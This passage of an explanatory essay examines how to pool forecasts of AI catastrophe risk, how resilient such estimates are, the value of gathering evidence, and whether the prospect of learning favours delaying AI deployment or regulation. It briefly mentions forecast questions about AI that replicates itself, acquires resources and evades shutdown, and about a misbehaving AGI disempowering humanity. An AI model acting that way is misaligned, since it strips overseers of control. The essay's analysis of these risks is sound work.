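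A more direct check is to multiply each respondent's own six answers, which keeps whatever correlation there is. Froolow did this when a reader suggested it:

| | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic forecasts, mixing people's answers | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each respondent's own answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Some respondents skipped questions, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. Froolow judged that mixing the answers might be roughly halving his estimate, which he thought tolerable when the uncertainty covers a factor of ten or more. He seems about right about the size of the error. But the arithmetic mean that preserves the correlations between each person's answers is 17.3%, slightly above the Future Fund's own 15%, so using it removes the essay's challenge to the fund. The objection about averages has the larger effect. Switching from the geometric to the arithmetic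 mean raises the estimate six- or sevenfold, while keeping each person's answers together raises it by less than a factor of two.

The 1.6% figure also depends heavily on a few extreme answers. When Froolow dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each step, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. He had already replaced answers of 0% and 100% with 1% and 99%, because certainty can't be converted into usable odds. Those replacement values are arbitrary, and the geometric mean is much more sensitive to them than the arithmetic mean is.

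Critics also questioned the six-step structure. In Carlsmith's model, every step has to happen for a catastrophe to occur, so each extra step lowers the total probability. In a rival model, avoiding catastrophe might require several things to go right. If these models are mutually exclusive, their results should also be averaged arithmetically, and 20% credence in a model with a 50% risk would contribute 10 percentage points by itself. Froolow agreed that uncertainty about the model needed investigation, but he thought a different structure might either raise or lower the estimated risk of the particular catastrophe in the contest.

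### Forecasters who are peers

However, the 42 respondents are all estimating the risk in the same world, not in 42 possible ones. If several people have each weighed all the arguments and reached different figures, we may think that each figure is partial evidence about that world, rather than that one is exactly right and the rest are wrong. Many people who study forecasting prefer the geometric mean of odds in this situation.

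One reason to use the geometric mean of the odds is that it takes extreme estimates into account. Suppose an outsider says 10% and an equally careful colleague with inside information says 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%. If the colleague had made the much stronger claim of 0.01%, the arithmetic mean would barely change, to 5.005%, while the geometric mean of the odds would fall from about 1% to 0.3%.

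This sensitivity can also be a weakness. If the colleague's figure were one in a trillion, the geometric mean would be about one in three million, even though an equally trusted forecaster says 10%. If the colleague said zero, the geometric mean would be zero regardless of the other forecast. Estimates that extreme more often come from a model that omits something than from overwhelming evidence. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), which concerns pooling predictions from language models, notes that the geometric method emphasizes consensus and is sensitive to probabilities near zero, whereas the arithmetic mean tends to preserve disagreement.

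The geometric mean also has an attractive property called external Bayesianity. If the forecasters agree on how strongly a new piece of evidence bears on the question, they get the same result whether they update before or after pooling. An equally weighted arithmetic mean doesn't have this property. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post defending the arithmetic mean, considers two experts who give 1% and 10%. Suppose they learn something that triples the odds. Averaging first and then updating gives 14.9%, while averaging the experts' updated estimates gives 14.0%.

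The post's writer replied that new evidence should also change how much we trust each expert. The 10% expert thought this evidence more likely than the 1% expert did, so she deserves slightly more weight once it appears. With the weights adjusted from 50–50 to about 54–46 in her favour, the second method also gives 14.9%. External Bayesianity therefore favours the geometric mean if we insist on giving the experts equal weight whatever happens, but not if we believe that one of them is right.

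In 2014, Satopää and colleagues compared several methods on answers from about 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions in a forecasting tournament. The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean and the median. "Extremizing", which means raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1 to push the result away from 50%, made it more accurate still. An informal check on 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus found the same order among the three simple methods, with average squared errors of 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean.

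These differences are small and may arise partly because the forecasters were underconfident. The geometric mean usually gives a more extreme answer than the arithmetic mean, which helps when individual forecasts are too close to 50%. In the Metaculus data, forecasters were much more underconfident before 2020 than after. No one can run this kind of test on human extinction, or on many events with probabilities as low as one in a thousand.

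*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the geometric mean only qualified support. It pooled five independent runs of an AI forecaster on each question. Averaging the log-odds did not consistently beat averaging the probabilities, and the paper describes its preference for log-odds as empirical, not formal. One practical advantage of log-odds was that failed runs, which counted as 50%, distorted the average less. If the other four runs gave about 95%, a failed run lowered the arithmetic mean by about 9 percentage points and the log-odds average by about 4.

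In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) instead simulated situations in which they knew the correct probability. Geometric averaging was exactly right only in special cases, such as when two sources have the same evidence or both exaggerate their log-odds by a factor of two. When a question was ambiguous and either of two readings could be intended, the arithmetic mean was exact and the geometric mean lost 0.002 bits per forecast. (Losing 0.01 bits per bet would halve a gambler's relative wealth over 100 bets.) The geometric mean's loss is tiny here, but it grows when estimates are far apart and close to zero. Using 4.6% instead of 10% in the two-world example loses about 0.036 bits, some 18 times as much.

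Neither average is right when the two sources have independent evidence. If two models start from a 50% prior (their probability before seeing any evidence) and independent observations take each of them to 80%, the combined probability is 94%. Any average would stay at 80%, because it doesn't add one model's evidence to the other's. The correct rule is to multiply the two estimates' odds and then divide by the prior odds, since both estimates already include the prior. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) shows the error from skipping the division. With a prior of 80% and two reports of about 89%, multiplying the odds alone gives 98.5%, but the right answer is 94.1%.

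A card game shows that the reported estimates alone may not determine which single number to use. Someone deals a jack, a queen and a king to three players, one card each, and the king wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each says that the third has a 50% chance of winning. Neither can have the king, since a player who held it would have said 0%. Together, the two 50% estimates therefore imply that the third player is certain to win.

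One of Froolow's critics suggested pooling the experts' estimates of each parameter geometrically, using the results to work out the range of possible risks, and then basing decisions on the arithmetic mean of that range. This fits the difference between pooling opinions and averaging over possible worlds, as long as the last step keeps the correlations between parameters. But whether to pool geometrically still depends on how the experts reached their views. If one AI forecaster says 1% and another says 19%, and they are describing rival theories that seem equally likely, the answer is 10%. If they are peers who have considered the same evidence, the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 4.6%, is defensible. If both started at 1% and then looked at independent evidence, the answer is 19%, because the forecaster who still says 1% found nothing that pointed either way.

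## When is it worth learning more before deciding?

Two people who both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% should make the same choice if they have to choose today. If they can investigate first, they may have good reason to act differently, because one may expect new evidence to move her estimate far from 10% while the other expects his to stay close to it.

### How far a credence might move

EA Forum's *Credal resilience* defines a credence as more resilient the less its holder expects new evidence to change it. Brian Skyrms developed the idea in a 1977 paper and measured resilience by the largest shift that any of a chosen set of facts would cause, however unlikely those facts were. The philosopher James Joyce later linked resilience to the weight of a person's evidence, which is how much evidence she has rather than which way it points.

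Suppose two engineers each think an AI system has a 10% chance of failing at its next task. One has hardly tested the system, and the other has watched it attempt about a thousand similar tasks. Statisticians often describe beliefs about an unknown failure rate with a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which has an average of a/(a + b). Each failure adds 1 to a, and each success adds 1 to b. If the first engineer starts with Beta(1, 9) and the second with Beta(100, 900), a single result affects them very differently:

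| | Before | After one failure | After one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Beta(100, 900) | 10% | 10.1% | 10.0% |

In repeated trials like these, one failure raises the credence by the variance of the possible failure rates divided by their average. If the 1% and 19% in the two-world example were a machine's possible failure rates, the variance would be 0.0081 and the average 0.1, so one failure would raise the credence by 8.1 percentage points, almost as much as for the first engineer.

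Nobody can observe an AI catastrophe and then revise their estimate for the next one, so the evidence has to be about something else, such as how AI systems behave in tests. A credence can therefore be widely spread and still resilient. Suppose someone thinks the probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, which gives her an overall credence of 10%. Learning which was right would move her nine points, but if no experiment could help her tell them apart, she should expect to stay at 10%.

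However far she expects her credence to move, the average of her possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities, should equal her current one. The first engineer, for example, has a 90% chance of falling by 0.9 points and a 10% chance of rising by 8.2, which almost exactly cancel out. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms derives the same rule for any change of belief that a person regards in advance as genuine learning, even if it comes from thinking harder without new observations.

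### What a test is worth

The company in the two-world example can deploy its system now for an expected +2 units. If it could first run a test that reveals which world it is in, it would deploy only in the 1% world. That raises the expected value of its choice to 5.5 units, so the test is worth up to 3.5 units. This is the value of information, or how much better a decision is expected to turn out if one learns something before making it. The test is worth nothing to a company with a settled 10%, because the company would learn nothing from it.

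Even the settled company could gain from knowing in advance whether deployment would end in catastrophe. That knowledge would be worth 8.8 units to either company, because each could deploy in the 90% of cases that turn out well and hold back in the rest. Being settled at 10% means that no available evidence short of the outcome itself would change the company's estimate.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose the test should give a reassuring result in the 1% world and an alarming one in the 19% world, and is equally accurate in both:

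| Accuracy | Risk after a reassuring result | Risk after an alarming result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 19% | 3.5 |
| 80% | 4.6% | 15.4% | 1.7 |
| 60% | 8.2% | 11.8% | 0 |

The 60% accurate test changes the company's credence, but either result leaves that credence below the decision threshold of 12%. The company will deploy either way, so it would waste any money it spent on the test.

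Even a perfect test can be worthless when the spread is wide. If deployment brought 25 units of benefit instead of 12, it would be worth +24 in the 1% world and +6 in the 19% world, so the company would deploy in both and gain nothing by learning which one it was in. A narrower spread can matter more if it straddles the threshold. With 12 units of benefit and equal chances of 11% and 13%, deployment is worth +1 or −1, and a perfect test is worth half a unit.

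Evidence is more likely to have some value when the choice is about how much to do. If the best amount for a government to spend on safety research rises smoothly with the risk, evidence that moves its estimate of the risk from 10% to 11.8% changes that amount slightly. Skyrms describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s in which the philosopher Frank Ramsey analysed choices of this kind and found that any relevant evidence has some value. That value may still be too small to make the evidence worth gathering.

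### Good's theorem

I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, under some assumptions, free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Savage had proved a form of this result in 1954. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended it to observations that make a claim more probable without making it certain.

The proof compares two ways of choosing. Someone who chooses now has to take one option whatever the evidence would have shown. Someone who learns first can take the best option for each result. If each result has probability P(result), then

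sum over results of [P(result) × value of the best option given that result] ≥ value of the best option now

She can't do worse on average by learning first, because she can ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway. She does equally well on average either way only if one option is best, or tied for best, after every result, as with the 60% accurate test.

Learning can still turn out badly. In the 1% world, an 80% accurate test gives an alarming result one time in five, and the company then gives up a deployment worth +11. The theorem implies only that such losses are, on average, no larger than the gains.

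Good's argument assumes that gathering information has no drawbacks and that the same options remain open afterwards. Waiting for evidence about AI can break both assumptions, since delay has drawbacks and someone else may take an irreversible step in the meantime. The argument also assumes that investigating the facts doesn't change them. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it. Testing a dangerous AI system could go wrong in a similar way if running it under realistic conditions risked the accident the test was meant to prevent.

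The person must also be certain that she will respond to the evidence correctly. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that people have good reason to doubt that they will, and that maximizing expected utility can then require them to refuse free information. Suppose the company's managers think there is a probability m that they will read a perfect test backwards without noticing. If they do, they will deploy in the 19% world and hold back in the 1% world, which is worth −3.5 units on average. Deciding with the test is therefore worth 5.5 − 9m units, which is less than the +2 they can get without it if m is above about 39%. For the 80% accurate test, the limit is about 31%. The managers would have to consider themselves very prone to error to reject either test for this reason.

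Neth notes that the theorem doesn't cover decisions about what other people should learn. Suppose a regulator thinks deployment is justified only if the risk is below 5%, while the company would deploy at anything below 9%. If the company puts the risk at 10%, it holds back, as the regulator wants. If a test's most reassuring result would lower that estimate to 7%, the company might deploy when the regulator thinks it shouldn't, so the regulator has reason to prefer that the company never runs the test.

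Some rival theories of rational choice also allow people to refuse free information. Evidential decision theorists judge an act partly by what it indicates about the world, including facts the act can't affect. Skyrms considers a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put $1 million in an opaque box only if the predictor expects you to leave behind a transparent box containing $1,000. An evidential decision theorist takes just the opaque box. She would presumably turn down a free look inside it, because after looking she would take both boxes, and taking both is a sign that the opaque one is empty. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that Good's theorem also fails for people with imprecise beliefs, given plausible existing theories of how they should decide.

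Many philosophers and economists count this against the rival theories, since paying to avoid free evidence looks irrational. Neth thinks the argument needs serious qualification, because someone who maximizes expected utility but doubts her own future reasoning may also pay to avoid free evidence.

### What forecasters expected to learn by 2030

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and two domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Each participant estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks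 of reading, online debate and video calls, the sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the response of policymakers or the public to AI risk.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their estimates. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks, the researchers turned about eleven of the most promising ideas into forecasting questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. The researchers developed the best of the resulting 33 questions into four more rigorous ones, which participants spent about an hour on. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe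 would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

Rosenberg and colleagues scored the questions by how much the answer would change a person's estimate on average. They call this score the value of information, but it measures the change in the estimate whether or not that would change a decision. A high score therefore indicates low resilience, but the answer may still be useless for deciding if the person's decision threshold is far from their estimate.

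The best question was about 5% as informative as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen for the median concerned participant, and about 10% for the median sceptic. For example, a question would score about 5% for someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% and sees a one-in-five chance of an event that would lower her estimate to about 6%, if her estimate would otherwise rise to about 30%. Learning which world is actual in the two-world example would score 17% on the same scale.

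The table gives some of the answers. Each figure is a separate median, so the last two columns may not average to the group's overall estimate.

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |
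| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Testers find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| The same finding | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |

Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This makes sense because those people would presumably have learned something important, but a funder can't tell from it which research to pay for.

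The sceptics' estimates were too low for them to expect large upward moves. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to ending up above 1%, because that alone would bring the average of their possible future estimates above 0.1%. An estimate close to zero will therefore look resilient when judged by its average movement. It can still rise steeply if something unlikely happens, as the tenfold increase in the last row shows. By Skyrms's 1977 measure, then, the sceptics were less resilient than their small expected movements suggest.

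The question about self-replicating AI did the most to bring the two sides together. The question was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar project would find that AI had the capabilities to replicate itself. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants, given the pseudonyms Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9%. They calculate that learning the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% if testers found the capabilities and fall to 19.4% if they didn't, while Blake's would barely change.

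However, Yael doesn't expect to end up with a lower estimate on average. Yael gives the finding a 31.5% chance, and at that probability Yael's two possible later estimates average 22.9%. The expected gap between Yael and Blake narrows only because the calculation gives the finding a 22% chance, a compromise between Yael's 31.5% and Blake's 15%. This puts more weight than Yael does on the result that would reassure Yael. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that a single question is unlikely to reduce a large disagreement by much, because if such a question existed, the two sides would already disagree less.

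These results come from a small group, and the researchers didn't ask how participants would respond to several surprising events together, which might change their views much more than any single event. Most of the questions resolve in 2030, so it is too early to see whether people will change their minds as they predicted. Even then, it will be unclear how much accurate predictions about AI in 2030 should increase anyone's trust in a forecast for 2100.

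It is also unclear how many decisions depend on who is right. One participant thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%, because both are far too high. If so, the threshold for these policies is below 1%, and evidence that moved people from one figure to the other would not change which policy they should choose.

### Telling high-risk worlds from low-risk ones

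Froolow urged funders to spend significantly more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. To see which research would help most, he compared the synthetic forecasts that put the risk below 3% with those that put it above 35%. They differed most on whether someone would deliberately give AGI a catastrophic task and whether a misbehaving AGI could disempower humanity. Because his essay was about AI that is out of control, he favoured research on the second question, particularly on whether people could stop an AI that had already gained substantial resources. Among the survey respondents, non-experts thought the chance of stopping such an AI was roughly even, while those who called themselves experts put it at about one in four.

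This comparison identifies the opinions that separate high forecasts from low ones, but it doesn't show that anyone could find out which are right. If answers to a step vary widely, that step will tend to separate the forecasts even if no experiment could settle it.

Froolow's recommendation is also in tension with his claim that most work to reduce AI risk that was cost-effective before his essay would remain so afterwards. If a fall in the estimated risk from 15% to 1.6% wouldn't change whether that work deserves funding, learning that we live in a low-risk world would do little to improve that funding decision. The research would be more valuable for deciding whether to take steps that only a higher risk would justify, such as halting AI development altogether.

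Evidence can distinguish the two kinds of world only if it is more likely in one than in the other. Even the question about self-replicating AI was ambiguous. A positive finding would have made some concerned participants more worried, because it would mean that dangerous AI was closer, and others less worried, because it would show that testing worked and might prompt governments to act. But nearly all participants thought it would be a bad sign if the computing power needed to match the best AI performance in some major field fell a hundredfold within a month, since this would suggest that AI had found extraordinary ways to make itself more efficient.

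The right evidence to look for also depends on who has to be convinced. A theoretical solution to the alignment problem, accepted by most people who had studied it carefully, would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2% but leave the median sceptic's unchanged. Sceptics cared more about whether anyone was developing technology that could kill everyone and whether AI systems sought power in practice.

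In the two-world example, a sudden gain in efficiency would be a useful warning sign, because AI speeds up AI research in the 19% world. Suppose the chance of seeing such a gain in the next few years is 30% in that world and 2% in the 1% world. The overall chance of seeing it is then 16%. If it appears, the credence in catastrophe rises from 10% to 17.9%, and the company would hold back. If it doesn't, the credence falls to 8.5%, and the company would deploy. Watching for the sign before deciding is therefore worth 0.94 units, about a quarter of the value of a perfect test. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay loses less than that.

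## Does the prospect of learning favour caution now or waiting to regulate?

Evidence about AI risk is useful only to people who can still act on it. A company that deploys a system and then learns that it is in the 19% world may be unable to withdraw it, perhaps because copies have spread. Similarly, a government can't recover the money it spent on an expensive safety regime if it later learns that it is in the 1% world. Expecting to learn is therefore a reason to avoid commitments that are hard to undo, which can include both deployment and regulation.

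### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to build on a wilderness. A government that leaves the land alone can still build later, but it can't restore the wilderness after building on it. If it expects to learn more about how much people value the land, leaving it alone has an extra benefit, which a calculation based only on today's averages misses. This benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known is called the option value of waiting. Environmental economists usually call it "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

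In the two-world example, deploying now is worth 2 units, and waiting to learn which world is actual before choosing is worth 5.5 units minus the value lost by delaying. A company that could never withdraw its system should therefore wait if the delay would lose less than 3.5 units. Deployment can be premature even though its expected value is positive, because that value is relative to never deploying, and the company could also deploy later.

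To see the effect of irreversibility, suppose deployment brings half its benefit and half its risk in each of two years, and the company learns after the first year which world it is in. A year of deployment is then worth +5.5 in the 1% world and −3.5 in the 19% world, or +1 on average.

| | Company can withdraw | Company cannot withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 3.75 | 2 |
| Wait a year | 2.75 | 2.75 |

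A company that can withdraw should deploy now. It gets +1 in the first year and an average of +2.75 in the second, because it continues only in the 1% world. A company that can't withdraw gets only +1 in each year, so it should wait. One that is unsure whether it could withdraw should wait if it puts the chance that it can't above about 57%. If the risk were known to be 10%, waiting would lose the first year's +1.

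### When learning favours less precaution

Precautions can be irreversible too. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy may be as irreversible as the loss of a benefit, and gives the example of spending on equipment that has only one use, such as fishing fleets.

Suppose the safeguard that halves the risk costs a government 4 units, which it can never recover. Buying it now yields an average gain of 1 unit. If the government first learns which world it is in, it buys only in the 19% world, where the safeguard is worth 9.5 units, and the average gain is 2.75 units. The option value therefore favours waiting to regulate. But the government is unprotected while it waits, so if more than about 37% of the risk falls in that period, it should buy the safeguard now.

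Governments can also choose how much to do. Suppose a government has two years to reduce 12 units of danger from AI. Removing x units in a year costs x²/2, so each extra unit in the same year costs more than the last. If R units remain at the end, the loss is θR²/2, where θ is equally likely to be 0 (the danger is harmless) or 2. A government that will learn nothing should remove 4 units each year. One that will learn θ after the first year should remove only 3 units in that year, then 6 more if θ is 2 and none if θ is 0. It does less at first because early work is wasted if the danger is harmless, and because it can do more later if the danger is real.

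Larry Epstein published a general theorem about such choices in 1980. It depends on how the benefit of slightly more early action varies with what people will later believe. In the example, if the government has already removed 4 units, the benefit of removing slightly more is 8 × m/(1 + m) per unit, where m is its later estimate of θ. The benefit is 4 if m stays at 1, but averages only 2.7 if m is equally likely to be 0 or 2, because the graph of the benefit against m bends downwards. The prospect of better information favours less early action if this graph bends downwards throughout, and more if it bends upwards throughout. If it does neither, the theorem doesn't determine which is better.

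Limits on later action can reverse the result. If the government can remove at most 3 units in the second year, it should remove 4.5 in the first whether or not it will learn. If θ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8 instead of 0 or 2, it should remove slightly more in the first year, about 4.6 units, if it will learn. This fits a condition that Alistair and David Ulph derived for global warming in 1997, which is that learning favours early control if the limit on later action would bind even without learning.

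Charles Kolstad (1996) considered pollution that accumulates and control equipment that has no other use. The accumulation justifies extra early control only if bad news could make people want to remove pollution faster than they can, while the equipment justifies less early control if good news could leave them with more of it than they want.

Even when nothing is irreversible, attitudes to risk can determine whether the prospect of learning favours caution now. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich (2000) studied a society that consumes a possibly harmful good now and will understand the harm better later. For a standard family of utility functions, they found that better information justifies less consumption now only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Prudence measures how strongly people save in response to risk, and risk aversion measures how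 much they dislike the risk itself. When relative risk aversion is constant, it must be below 1 to meet this condition. If it is above 1, the prospect of learning favours consuming more now.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that learning favours the more flexible choice in more cases than economists generally recognize. The effect fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods, but holds if information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. The company and government examples above both meet this second condition. After the first year, information is worth 1.75 units to the company that waited and nothing to the one that can't withdraw. For the government, though, the flexible choice is to hold off buying the safeguard. Whether learning supports caution therefore depends on whether the deployment or the precaution would be harder to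 undo.

### Waiting for evidence to arrive

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) treats deployment as the irreversible step. It models an economy in which every sector can switch to a new technology, such as generative AI, that makes output grow faster. Nobody knows whether the technology will turn out to have very harmful uses, an event the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors that already use the technology can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities. People learn just by waiting, because the longer they go without a disaster, the lower the probability they should give to one ever happening, however few sectors have adopted AI.

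In the model's numerical example, the initial probability that AI will ever cause a disaster is 20%, and if it will, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. In a disaster, half of the sectors using AI would be unable to switch back and would suffer damage of one to five times their output. By the model's formulas, after 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%, and only about 3% of sectors should be using AI. Adoption later speeds up. If AI raises a sector's growth rate from 2% to 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years.

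If AI raises growth to 3.8% instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth justifies slower adoption partly because the damage from a disaster would grow faster too. It also puts more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a risk-neutral planner, so this caution comes entirely from irreversibility and learning.

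They also note that if the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance of large damage lengthens the best delay, even when the expected damage is small. The average again isn't enough to determine the delay, because people might be unable to give up the technology if the damage turned out to be large.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. The best remedy is a separate tax on AI use in each sector. If governments can't set such taxes, they can still improve matters by banning AI from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. These recommendations depend on people learning at the same rate whatever they deploy. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might raise the risk or help people learn, and that the values of the important parameters are very uncertain.

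### Learning by deploying

Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that the effect of learning on the optimal rate of adoption depends heavily on where the evidence comes from. In his model, a planner doesn't know whether AI is harmful, and the chance of discovering harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

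Suppose full adoption of AI brings 1 unit of benefit per period, but also does 4 units of damage per period if AI is harmful. A planner who can't learn should adopt only if the probability of harm is below 25%. If the probability is 28%, adopting for one period has an expected value of −0.12. But full adoption would also reveal whether AI is harmful. If the planner can withdraw it after finding harm, there is a 72% chance of gaining 1 more unit and a 28% chance of stopping with no further loss. The plan is then worth +0.60 in total (ignoring discounting), so the prospect of learning favours adopting sooner.

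If the planner can't reverse adoption, the best plan is often a partial start. With a 20% probability of harm, AI should start in two-thirds of the economy, whereas a planner who couldn't learn would adopt it everywhere. With a 28% probability, it should start in about 43%, and above about 29% the planner shouldn't start at all. Gans compares these cases with "lab learning", in which evidence arrives without any deployment, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume:

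| Source of evidence | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Adopt more now | Optimists adopt less now; moderate pessimists adopt some |
| Laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt less now; pessimists do not change |

In this table, an optimist is someone who would adopt AI even without learning, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't. Gans thinks laboratories are better at finding direct effects than effects that depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once millions use it.

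Learning by deployment is much more plausible for the harms Gans emphasizes, such as misinformation and job losses, than for a catastrophe. A society can restrict a system after seeing it produce misinformation, but not after permanently losing control of it. Society could learn about catastrophic risk in time to act only if deployment first caused smaller, survivable failures that revealed it.

Both models also assume that the absence of harm is evidence of safety, which isn't always true. In the two-world example, suppose a trial deployment has an 80% chance of producing a visible failure in the 1% world and a 40% chance in the 19% world. If the trial produces no visible failures, the credence in the 19% world rises from 50% to 75%, and the expected credence in catastrophe rises from 10% to 14.5%, so the company should stop.

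### A speed limit that responds to evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology whose scale can never fall. Nobody knows at first whether it is good or bad for society. People learn both by expanding the technology and by waiting, and the two can interact because some side effects may become visible only when the technology has reached a large scale and enough time has passed. A firm chooses how fast to expand. It may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks because it ignores some of the harm or captures more of the gains.

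Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm can expand the technology in each period. The regulator works out how far she would expand it at each date if she controlled it, given the evidence she has, and makes that the firm's maximum. She raises the cap faster when the evidence is more reassuring.

The regulator doesn't need to know what the firm knows. If the firm stays below the cap despite its appetite for risk, it must have seen bad news or expect to learn something worth waiting for. Society has more to lose from expansion, so it also benefits from the firm's restraint. The regulator therefore does at least as well, on average, as she would by controlling the technology herself. The paper proves that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee across all the ways the firm might learn and the preferences it might have.

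The regulator also has no reason to abandon the speed limit later. A tax that discouraged expansion below the cap could make the firm stop too early, and the regulator would then want to change it. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only rule that avoids this problem while giving the best worst-case guarantee.

Delay can also give people time to reduce the danger, through safety research or new laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a speed limit remains the best rule if a dangerous technology can become safe over time, although the cap has to account for this. They don't estimate where the cap should be for AI.

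In June 2026 they wrote that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems seemed premature in hindsight. More powerful systems had not caused significant harm, and building them had taught people a lot. But hindsight is a weak test of a precaution, because a pause that guards against a 10% risk will usually look unnecessary afterwards even if it was the right choice.

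### When nobody knows how much safety a delay will buy

Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a different unknown, the productivity of safety research. A short delay can make AI much safer if the research is productive, but even a long delay may achieve little if it isn't. A regulator has to set the rules before she knows which is true.

She wants to keep two promises, that the chance of an irreversible loss of human control will stay below a ceiling in every month, and that no advance in AI will arrive more than 12 months late. A longer delay could let a rival overtake the leading laboratory. Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. This takes 18 months at full speed, so the laboratory has at most 30 months, including the permitted delay.

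Without any safety research, the monthly danger from the final system would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If the laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan treats as standard, so researchers would need at least 17.2 months in total. If their productivity were less than 57% of the standard, they would need more than 30 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

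Gan then describes a policy that can keep them if productivity is at least 69% of the standard value. For the first year, the laboratory stops improving its AI and uses all its computing power for safety research. It then develops AI along the original path, a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs only 12.5% of that power instead of 50%, and the laboratory can use the rest for safety.

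At 69% productivity, this policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed with standard productivity. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. They would get no value from these services in the first two years, because the laboratory would not provide any until month 30.

The policy has to work at the lowest productivity of safety research that the regulator can't rule out, however unlikely that is. If she thinks safety research is probably very productive but can't rule out half the standard value, she can't promise to keep both limits. Someone maximizing expected utility would instead weigh each possible productivity by its probability, and might accept a small chance of missing the deadline. Better evidence is valuable under Gan's approach because it raises the lowest productivity the regulator has to consider. If she could rule out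 anything below the standard value, the policy of this kind that sacrifices the least would start with 7.5 months of safety research and lose 4.1% of five-year services.

The numbers come from judgments rather than measurements. The AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI, supplied the 75% risk, the 18-month timetable and the year of acceptable delay. It also judged that a regime of outside risk assessments would lower the risk to about 40%, and Gan chose the standard productivity to match that figure. He cites much lower estimates of the overall danger, including surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. The 8% follows from the AI Futures Project's judgments and is only as reliable as they are.

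Slowing development could even increase the risk. Gan distinguishes the danger of operating a powerful system for another month from the danger of building a stronger one. If safety research achieved nothing, slower development would expose people to each dangerous system for longer. Under that assumption, reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety would raise the risk of catastrophe in his scenario by 5.4 percentage points, and requiring the laboratory to use older AI models for its research would raise it by 16.8 points.

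### Rivals who do not wait

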